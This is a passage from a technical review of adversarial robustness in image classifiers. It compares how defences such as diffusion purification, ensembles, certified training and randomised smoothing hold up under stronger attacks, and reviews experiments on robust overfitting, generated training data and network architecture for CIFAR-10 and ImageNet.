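Researchers also keep citing defences after stronger attacks have lowered their scores. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, cite three works for the strongest widely adopted robustness results: Bartoldson's, MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE. Stable Neural ODE's score has fallen even more than MeanSparse's. This defence takes the 2021 network of Rebuffi and colleagues and adds a block governed by a differential equation, designed so that small disturbances die out. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. When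 RobustBench's evaluators also tried images made to fool Rebuffi's original network, accuracy dropped to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

MeanSparse's ImageNet claim has had no comparable test. Its developers reported 59.64% robust accuracy, up from 59.56% for the base model, a difference of four images in 5,000. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 58.5% for a MeanSparse model on a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images. It also reports 58.3% for RobustBench's ImageNet leader, which scores 59.68% on the leaderboard, so the choice of images may explain most of the drop. Wang also designed the attack to target a defence other than MeanSparse. The ImageNet claim is therefore unrefuted, but the gain is too small to matter much even if it is real.

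In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a range of defences that do extra computation on each image at test time. None significantly improved on an ordinary fixed network, and some made the underlying network less robust while taking longer to run.

### Why ordinary adversarially trained models keep their scores

Networks defended by adversarial training alone have lost much less accuracy to stronger attacks. The attacks that brought other defences close to zero took fewer than two percentage points off the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues had measured for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017.

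Scores for newer networks have fallen even less. For eleven models from Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues, RobustBench lists a second result from MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. The largest drop was 0.13 points, for the smallest network trained with 100 million generated images, and the average was under 0.05. The developers ran these attacks themselves, but that matters less than usual here because a weak attack would only have left AutoAttack's score unchanged.

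MALT (Melamed and colleagues, 2024) tested a more specific weakness in AutoAttack, whose targeted attacks try only a few of the wrong classes, usually those the network scores highest. On CIFAR-100, with 99 wrong classes, this could miss an easier target. MALT chooses targets by estimating how far the image would have to move to reach each class, using both the score and the gradient. It broke only one more test image than AutoAttack on the leading CIFAR-100 model, and only six more of the 10,000 on a smaller network from the same paper, lowering that network's accuracy from 38.83% to 38.77%.

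Gains from adversarial training have largely held up against stronger attacks, probably because of the training itself. It runs PGD against the network thousands of times, and a network with masked gradients would stop learning from those attacks. Masking can happen with single-step training, but it seems to be rare with several steps, random starts and no unusual operations. Someone may still find a completely new kind of attack, though attackers have had since 2017 to look for one.

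### Certified training and randomised smoothing

Stronger attacks cannot reduce the robustness that a certified defence has proved. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), comes with such a proof. Its training combines two ways of bounding the network's outputs. The simpler one, interval bound propagation, starts from the range each pixel value can take, such as 92 to 108, and calculates the range of every later value in the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest for every other class, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

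The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose a and b each lie between 92 and 108, one unit computes a − b, and the next adds b back. The result is a, so its true range is 92 to 108. But interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of b as independent, so it gives a range of −16 to 16 for the first unit and 76 to 124 for the second. Across many layers, this can make the bounds useless unless the network is trained to keep them narrow, and networks trained this way are worse classifiers.

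The 2020 network has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, about the same as Mądry's network under attack. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% by proof, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The 32% figure is far better supported than 73.71%, but it is less than half as high. Later certified networks may do better, but on the leaderboard proven robustness has come with much lower accuracy.

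Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify every copy and take the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class would win a share p of the votes, no change with an l2 length below the following radius can alter the answer:

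$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the winning class gets 84% of the votes (p = 0.84), R is about 0.5. Nobody can count the votes over all possible noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate p from 100,000 samples and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

This method suits l2 budgets much better than l-infinity ones. Covering every l-infinity change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image requires an l2 radius of 1.74, and with the same noise the leading class would need more than 99.9% of the votes. More noise would lower that threshold, but it would also hide image detail the classifier needs.

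In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used an existing diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images, to remove the added noise before classification. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for l2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. The 71% cannot be compared directly with the 59.68% of RobustBench's ImageNet leader, which was tested against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, such a change can have an l2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the certified limit. CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison, because both approaches have results for an l2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified about 65% there, while the best adversarially trained model keeps 84.97% under attack.

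### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models can also clean an image without giving a certificate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds some noise to the incoming image and then runs a diffusion model to remove it. The attacker's changes should disappear with the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The paper reported up to 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks of 8/255, close to the best adversarially trained models today.

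Gradients are hard to use against DiffPure because it is random and passes each image through about a hundred denoising steps. Computing an exact gradient through all of them requires a lot of memory, so the developers used a lower-memory method that approximately reconstructs the intermediate steps.

Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced that approximation with exact gradients through a shortened version of the process, averaged over repeated runs. Ordinary PGD with these gradients lowered the same defence's accuracy to about 51%, slightly less than TRADES achieved in 2019. Another attack, DiffAttack (2023), also cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. Because two independent groups found a similar gap with different methods, it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one attack.

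Habibi and colleagues still compare against DiffPure's original figure of 71.29%, which they treat as the best earlier result for a randomised defence.

### Ensembles

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) claimed one of the largest robustness gains of recent years in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their classifier receives several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It makes predictions from several of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. It combines these predictions using a rule that keeps a single, extremely confident prediction from deciding the outcome.

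Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, they reported about 78% and 51%, which would have been records by a wide margin.

Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr tested the defence within months and published the result in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found that both the randomness and the voting rule hid the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques were enough to overcome both. Their attacks reduced accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both datasets. Researchers re-evaluated the defence quickly partly because the claimed gain was large, and they may take much longer to test a defence that claims half a point as closely.

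Ensembles that include an adversarially trained network have held up better, though they do not raise robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the outputs of an ordinary accurate network with those of a robust network that was not retrained for mixing. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. The *Better Diffusion Models* network with the same robust architecture has 75.22% and 42.66%, so mixing raised clean accuracy by almost eight points and lowered robust accuracy by less than one. The robust figure comes from the developers' own adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered their score by only 0.11 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard lists no outside evaluation.

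### New claims in 2026

Habibi and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 score of 76.63%, higher than any on RobustBench, for a network trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100 they report 50.44%, almost eight points above the leaderboard's record. Their network replaces ordinary units with oscillators, each represented by an arrow of fixed length whose rotation depends on the image and on neighbouring oscillators. If an attacker disturbs a few oscillators, the others should pull them back into alignment. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

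The oscillators start from random positions, so the model falls outside RobustBench's entry rules. Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which keeps only the gradient-based PGD attacks and averages 20 runs for each gradient. They also tried several other attacks, and the results conflict. Accuracy falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, from 79.80% with ten to 76.10% with a hundred, and Square Attack does worse than the gradient-based attacks, leaving 81.81%. Both results are what one would expect from useful gradients. The transfer attack, however, used images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 and did better than the white-box attacks:

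| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Oscillator network alone | With predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model could also use those transferred images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, already below the adversarially trained record. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. For the oscillator network alone, the white-box attack is stronger than the transfer attack, as expected. Pretraining then adds 11.65 points against the white-box attack but only 3.54 against the transferred images. Much of the apparent gain from pretraining may therefore come from gradients that are harder for the attack to follow rather than from a more robust network.

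When Habibi and colleagues gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are tightly coupled, while four dimensions leave room for an attack to succeed. The same pattern could also appear if two-dimensional oscillators mainly disrupted the attack's gradients, although the transfer results suggest that at least some of the robustness is real. An attack designed for the oscillators would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have published one.

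Wang's 2026 method keeps adversarial training and changes only the final classification step. An ordinary network compares an image's features with a set of weights for each class, which Wang argues makes its scores too sensitive to small changes. The new method instead measures the distance from the features to a typical example of each class. It builds these examples partly from averages over the training data and partly from the network's initial predictions for the current batch of images, so the final prediction for one image can depend on which others are in the batch.

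Those first guesses pick a single most likely class, which blocks gradients. Wang therefore attacked two substitutes, the original classifier and a smooth version of the new one, and tested the resulting images on the real model. Wang also used Square Attack. An earlier design that relied entirely on the guesses failed because images that fooled the original classifier also fooled the new one. For the final design, built on Bartoldson's model, Wang reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

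This evaluation is more careful than most, but its attack is somewhat weak. Wang's attack left Bartoldson's unmodified model with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 73.71% under AutoAttack, and it was also about 0.6 points weaker than AutoAttack on the *Better Diffusion Models* network. A gain of 2.3 points under an attack from the method's own developer leaves the method about where MeanSparse stood before the BPDA evaluation.

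## Experiments on training data

The CIFAR-10 records suggest that adversarial training was short of data, but the record networks also differed in size, training length and method. Experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence. The first sign of a shortage came from running adversarial training on the original photographs for too long.

### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train an ordinary image classifier for as long as their computing resources allow, since its test accuracy rarely gets worse even after it fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce accuracy on attacked test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy throughout training. After 100 epochs (passes through the training set), they cut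 the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Robust test accuracy soon peaked at 56.8% under ten-step PGD, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

They found it on every dataset they tried. The figures below are for l-infinity attacks. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of digits from house numbers.

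| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because accuracy there varied by about nine points over the last few epochs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under l2 attacks fell by only 2.7 points.

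The remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network saved at its best epoch. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, which looked like a large improvement on ordinary PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. When they stopped ordinary PGD training early, it reached 57.7% against the same attack. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost every improvement on PGD training published by then.

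Results under AutoAttack support this conclusion. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists 53.42% for an early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues. RobustBench lists 53.08% for TRADES, although the early-stopped network was twice as wide. Much of the nine-point gap between the 2018 and 2019 entries in the CIFAR-10 record may therefore be due to when training stopped.

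Early stopping doesn't require choosing the best epoch by test accuracy, which would be a form of cheating. With a small ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop and got 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set.

They also looked for a better remedy than early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the fall smoother but the peak lower. Wider networks had higher peaks but still fell afterwards. On the ResNet-18, penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the images gave peaks between 51.4% and 53.7%, about the same as early stopping. Only adding 500,000 photographs clearly helped, raising the peak to 59.8%.

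Networks appear to overfit by memorising the attacked training images. When Wang and colleagues trained on the 50,000 photographs alone, the training loss approached zero, and final robust accuracy was almost 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* also links robust overfitting to memorising particular training patterns, and finds the same behaviour in ordinary overfitting and in the sudden failures of single-step training.

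### Photographs without labels

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued that robustness mostly doesn't require labels. For example, the part of the TRADES loss that measures stability under attack doesn't use them. An earlier proof for a simple statistical model had suggested that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the same model, the additional examples can be unlabelled.

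Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, used it to guess labels for 500,000 new ones, and then trained a robust network on both sets with TRADES. The new photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and they used a classifier to pick out suitable ones. Their theory supports this selection, since if only half the unlabelled images are relevant to the task, the method needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many in total.

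Under the strongest attack tried, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, and most of that gain remained when the models were later tested with AutoAttack. The photographs helped robustness only in combination with adversarial training. A network trained normally on the same images and guessed labels had 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

Carmon and colleagues used SVHN to measure how much robust accuracy is lost when the extra training images have no labels. The dataset has 73,000 training images and 531,000 extra ones, all labelled. With the extra labels hidden, the extra images still raised robust accuracy by between 4 and 10 points. Using the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), published at the same time, reached a similar result on CIFAR-10, starting from 4,000 labelled images. Unlabelled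 images improved robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from the same number of labelled ones.

### Altering the photographs that already exist

Ordinary training often gets more out of a small dataset through augmentation, which alters each image while keeping its label usable. Cutout blanks a patch, CutMix pastes in part of another image, and mixup blends two images and their labels. Neither Cutout nor mixup had beaten early stopping in the tests by Rice and colleagues.

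*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), by Rebuffi and colleagues, found that these augmentation methods do help when combined with weight averaging, which means keeping a running average of the network's parameters during training and using the averaged network at the end. Augmentation reduces robust overfitting, which makes averaging work better. The combination raised robust accuracy by 2.87 points, from 57.20% to about 60.1%. The best model without added images on RobustBench reaches only 58.09%, so the leaderboard somewhat understates the robust accuracy achievable with 50,000 photographs.

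Data augmentation seems to make up for a shortage of images, and its benefit seems to disappear once a network has enough of them. When Wang and colleagues trained with 1 million generated images, none of the five augmentation methods they tested improved robust accuracy over the usual random cropping and flipping. CutMix lowered it from 63.35% to 62.81%.

### Images from a generator

The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Researchers then tried training a generative model on CIFAR-10's own photographs and using its output as extra data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combined generated images with the original photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) then compared several generators under the same conditions.

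They judged image quality partly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure for generators. To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through Inception, an existing image classifier, and record the values, or features, in one of its last layers. They then summarise each set of features by its mean μ and covariance Σ and measure how far apart the two summaries are:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

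With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones have 4 and 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better, but an exact copy of the real images would have a perfect FID of zero, so FID doesn't measure whether a generator produces anything new.

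For each generator, Gowal and colleagues made 1 million images and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the best mixture of these and the original photographs. They included a deliberately crude generator, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and produces only coloured blurs.

| Source of added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian blurs | 117.62 | 55.37% |
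| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, a generative adversarial network | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Robust accuracy mostly rises as FID falls, but DDPM beats StyleGAN2 by 2.56 points despite its slightly worse FID. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found diffusion models the most useful generators, in experiments on five datasets. It proposes another measure of quality, based on a discriminator trained to tell generated images from real ones. If small changes to the images make the discriminator fail, the two sets must be close together. This measure correctly predicted which generators would improve robustness most, and choosing the generated images with the best scores improved the results further.

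### Changing only the quality or only the number

Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the large ImageNet model) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. They then tested the quality and quantity of the generated data separately, again with a WideResNet-28-10.

Diffusion models produce crude images if they take too few denoising steps. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps while keeping the number of images at 1 million. They also compared a class-conditional generator, which draws an image of a requested class, with an unconditional one, whose images a separate classifier had to label.

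| Generator | Steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| class-conditional | 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% |
| unconditional | 5 | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| unconditional | 20 | 1.96 | 62.45% |

For each generator, a lower FID meant a more robust network. Most of the gain came from avoiding very poor images. Reducing FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added five points, and reducing it further to 1.82 added another half point. That last gain is probably real, since five repeats of the same training run varied by only about 0.12 points.

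FID is less reliable for comparing different generators. The class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID than the unconditional ones made in 20, yet they gave a slightly more robust network, perhaps because their labels were more accurate. EDM's five-step images also gave a more robust network than BigGAN's images did in the earlier experiment, even though EDM's FID was more than twice as high. However, the two papers used somewhat different training settings.

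Wang and colleagues then varied the number of images and kept the network and the length of training fixed:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
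| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

In the first row, accuracy under AutoAttack falls by nine points, which confirms the finding of Rice and colleagues. Robust overfitting is almost gone at 200,000 generated images and gone at 500,000, so early stopping no longer matters much for networks trained on generated data.

The gains are small beyond 1 million images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to use the extra images, but the training run was also too short. It lasted 400 epochs and used 35,000 generated images in each, or 14 million in total, so a network given 50 million images never saw most of them. Wang and colleagues also filtered the sets of up to 1 million images, keeping only the fifth of a larger pool that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently, but used every image for the larger sets. The table therefore probably understates the value of very large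 sets.

Experiments with longer training support this reading. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even at the best epoch. Extra images therefore make longer training worthwhile, and Bartoldson and colleagues later described this relationship between data and computation with scaling laws.

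Adding generated images and training for longer cut the share of test images that this network misclassified under attack from about 46% to 33%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.6% to 92.6%, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy narrowed only from 30 points to 25. The shortage of data accounts for a large part of the errors under attack but a much smaller part of the gap.

### Whether generated images are new information

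In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the generators learned only from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so their images can't contain any information about the ten classes beyond what was in those photographs and in the generator's design. But a classifier trained directly on the photographs may not use all of that information, and a generator could turn some of it into examples that the classifier can learn from. Several simpler explanations are also possible, and Gowal and colleagues tested most of them.

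The content of extra images clearly matters. If they helped only by making memorisation harder, the Gaussian blurs should have worked about as well as DDPM's images, but the blurs raised robust accuracy by only 0.93 points, compared with 6.29 for DDPM's images. Even that small gain may be slightly inflated, because Gowal and colleagues picked the best of several mixtures of blurs and photographs, and repeated runs without added images varied by about 0.4 points. The comparison does not include whatever early stopping had already gained by limiting memorisation.

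The generator might also be producing near-copies of its training photographs, in which case its images would work like ordinary augmentation. Gowal and colleagues tested this by taking 10,000 generated images and finding each one's nearest neighbour, in Inception's features, among 10,000 training photographs, 10,000 test photographs and the other generated images. For mixup, 90% of the nearest neighbours were training photographs and 4% were test photographs. For DDPM, the shares were 29.3% and 29.2%, so its images were no closer to its training photographs than to ones it had never seen. Because the comparison included only a fifth of the training set, it would miss most individual copies, but it would have revealed widespread copying.

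Accurate labels from an ordinary classifier help, but most of the benefit comes from the images. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their 95.68% accurate labeller with one that was only 74.47% accurate, the robust network still reached 58.15%, keeping more than half of the gain.

The remaining explanation is that a good generator fills in the space between the photographs with realistic new examples. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 1 million DDPM images and no photographs reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the real test set, four points more than the same architecture trained on the photographs alone. Its robust accuracy on fresh DDPM images was only 5.74 points higher than on real ones. When the network was trained on BigGAN images instead, its robust accuracy was 43.34% on real photographs and almost 52 points higher on BigGAN images. BigGAN's images were probably too uniform, so the network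 learned to classify them robustly without learning much about real photographs.

Gowal and colleagues also argued that larger networks can be trained on less realistic generated images. In theory, a network of unlimited size needs only correct labels and some chance of seeing every kind of realistic image, while a small one needs generated images that closely match the real distribution. They tested this by treating BigGAN's output as the real distribution and training on 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, a WideResNet-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18.

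Generated images are not equivalent to new photographs. The clearest evidence comes from TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. Without generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with images from one trained on all of ImageNet. These two runs also differed in the proportion of generated images, but used the same network, batch size, training length and number of generated images. Most of the ten-point gain therefore seems to depend on the additional photographs the second generator learned from.

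Generated images have helped less on ImageNet itself, which has about 25 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million of them and raised a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%, but a smaller ResNet-50 rose only from 42.57% to 42.75%. ImageNet may be less short of data, but the networks may also have been too small to benefit, and the generated images outnumbered the photographs by only 4 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

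Training on generated images may also teach a classifier only part of what the generator has learned. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations, the values it computes while processing an image, as well as its output. The paper finds that these representations are already partly robust, and trains the classifier to align its own with them. This improved adversarial training consistently across the datasets and settings tested. If the result holds up, earlier training left some of the information in the original photographs unused, and generating more images is not the only way to extract it.

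## Experiments on architecture and on ImageNet-scale training

Almost every CIFAR-10 robustness record since 2018 has used a WideResNet, an architecture designed in 2016 for ordinary training. The experiments on training data changed the images while keeping such a network fixed. Other researchers have tested different architectures, with the images and training recipe held constant.

### Depth, width and activation functions

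Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained twelve sizes of WideResNet on the CIFAR-10 photographs with the same recipe, PGD training with early stopping. Their robust accuracies were:

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
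| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

The largest network has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its robust accuracy is only 2.44 points higher. Adding 500,000 photographs to the smallest network's training raised its robust accuracy by 7.61 points, about three times the gain from the larger network. Small differences between neighbouring cells may be noise, since ten runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

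Extra layers seem to be a better use of computation than extra width. The network with 46 layers and width 15 has about as many weights as the one with 28 layers and width 20, and takes about as long to train. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust, or 0.66 points when both were also trained on the additional photographs.

Gowal and colleagues also compared activation functions, the operations a network applies to its values between layers. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its slope changes abruptly there. Earlier work on ImageNet had found that smooth functions improve adversarial training, perhaps because they give the attack better gradients. On CIFAR-10, the smooth function SiLU raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.40% without the extra photographs and from 58.41% to 59.54% with them. But two other smooth functions, GELU and softplus, did slightly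 worse than ReLU without the photographs, so smoothness alone can't explain the gain.

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the best activation function depends on the training recipe. ReLU usually did at least as well as the smooth functions after 100 epochs of training, but SiLU was better after 400 epochs with weight averaging.

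The recipe also mattered more than size in the final models of Gowal and colleagues. Combining SiLU with TRADES, weight averaging and a larger batch size raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-34-20 from 52.91% to 56.82%. The same combination gave 57.14% on a WideResNet-70-16, which has over 40% more weights.

### Redesigning the residual block

Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks and found larger gains with almost no extra weights. They changed the block, the repeated unit of a residual network, which computes a correction and adds it to its input. A WideResNet block computes this correction with two convolutions. A convolution calculates each output value from a small neighbourhood of the input, using the same weights at every position.

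The table below shows how successive changes to the block affect a network the size of a WideResNet-70-16. The robust accuracies were measured under a 40-step attack that was stronger than 20-step PGD on all five networks.

| Block | Change | Weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | 267 million | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | reduces the number of channels before the main convolution and restores it afterwards | 265 million | 55.07% |
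| + aggregated convolution | splits the main convolution into four parallel ones | 265 million | 55.53% |
| + hierarchical convolution | divides the channels into groups and passes each group's result to the next | 262 million | 56.94% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | rescales each channel according to its average over the image | 270 million | 57.78% |

Together the changes added 3.26 points, more than Gowal and colleagues had gained by making a network seven times as large. Clean accuracy also rose by about a point.

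The last change, squeeze-and-excitation, usually improves ordinary image classifiers, but its standard form lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 points. Huang and colleagues suspected that it amplified or suppressed some channels too strongly. They added a connection that carries the original values past the rescaling step, and the modified version improved robustness.

*Robust Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) also recommends squeeze-and-excitation, along with smooth activation functions, a particular range of network depths and widths, and convolutions in the first layer.

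A WideResNet has three stages, each at a lower resolution than the one before, and normally has the same number of blocks and the same width factor in each. Huang and colleagues tried 343 ways of distributing the blocks and 512 ways of distributing the width. Total depth or width barely predicted robustness, but the distribution mattered. The best networks had fewer blocks and less width in the last stage.

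They then traded width for depth at a fixed amount of computation. If stage i has Dᵢ blocks and width factor Wᵢ, depth's share is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i + \sum_i W_i}$$

A WideResNet-70-16 has 11 blocks and a width factor of 16 in each of its three stages, so r is 33/(33 + 48), or about 0.41. Robust accuracy was highest when r was about 0.7 and dropped quickly above that. One network in the study has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its r is 35/50, or 0.7. It was more robust than the WideResNet-70-16, although it has only one-fourteenth as many weights.

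### Smaller gains with better training

The benefit of a better design seems to shrink as training improves. Huang and colleagues built networks using their new block and their rule for depth and width, then compared them with WideResNets that use about as much computation. In the table, "small" means comparable to a WideResNet-28-10 and "large" means comparable to a WideResNet-70-16. All results are under AutoAttack, and the last row shows Peng's network.

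| Training | Size | WideResNet | New design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | small | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.76 |
| 400 epochs, weight averaging, CutMix | small | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.89 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | small | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.90 |
| 100 epochs | large | 52.80% | 56.29% | 3.49 |
| 400 epochs, weight averaging, CutMix | large | 60.07% | 61.10% | 1.03 |
| 50 million generated images | large | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

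Only the 100-epoch rows compare networks that one group trained the same way. The other WideResNet results come from other groups, and Peng's design differs from Huang's, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, a network designed using 50,000 photographs and a short training run may lose most of its advantage in a record-sized run. Wang's 2026 classification step would be an exception if its claimed gain on Bartoldson's network were confirmed.

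Based on the 61.10% result, which the developers measured themselves, robust accuracy with the original 50,000 photographs has risen about four points since 2020, compared with one point on the leaderboard.

### Transformers and convolutional networks on ImageNet

On ImageNet, robust accuracy differs much more between networks of similar size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists models with between 25 and 29 million weights whose robust accuracy ranges from 33.18%, for a ResNet-50, to 50.16%, for one of the paper's own networks. A model from *RobArch* (2023), which varied depth, width, activation function and other features while keeping the number of weights close to a ResNet-50's, falls between them at 44.12%. However, these models were also trained with different recipes.

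Singh and colleagues tried to separate the effects of design and training by comparing ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer (ViT). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels on a side in their models, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from all the patches, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values.

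ConvNeXt also starts by cutting the image into patches, but its patches are only 4 pixels on a side. Singh and colleagues replaced this step in both networks with a convolutional stem, a short series of overlapping convolutions that each halve the resolution. The transformer needs four of them to shrink the image by a factor of 16, and ConvNeXt needs two to shrink it by a factor of 4. Each row in the table adds one change to the training in the row above.

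| Training | ConvNeXt, patches | ConvNeXt, convolutions | ViT, patches | ViT, convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
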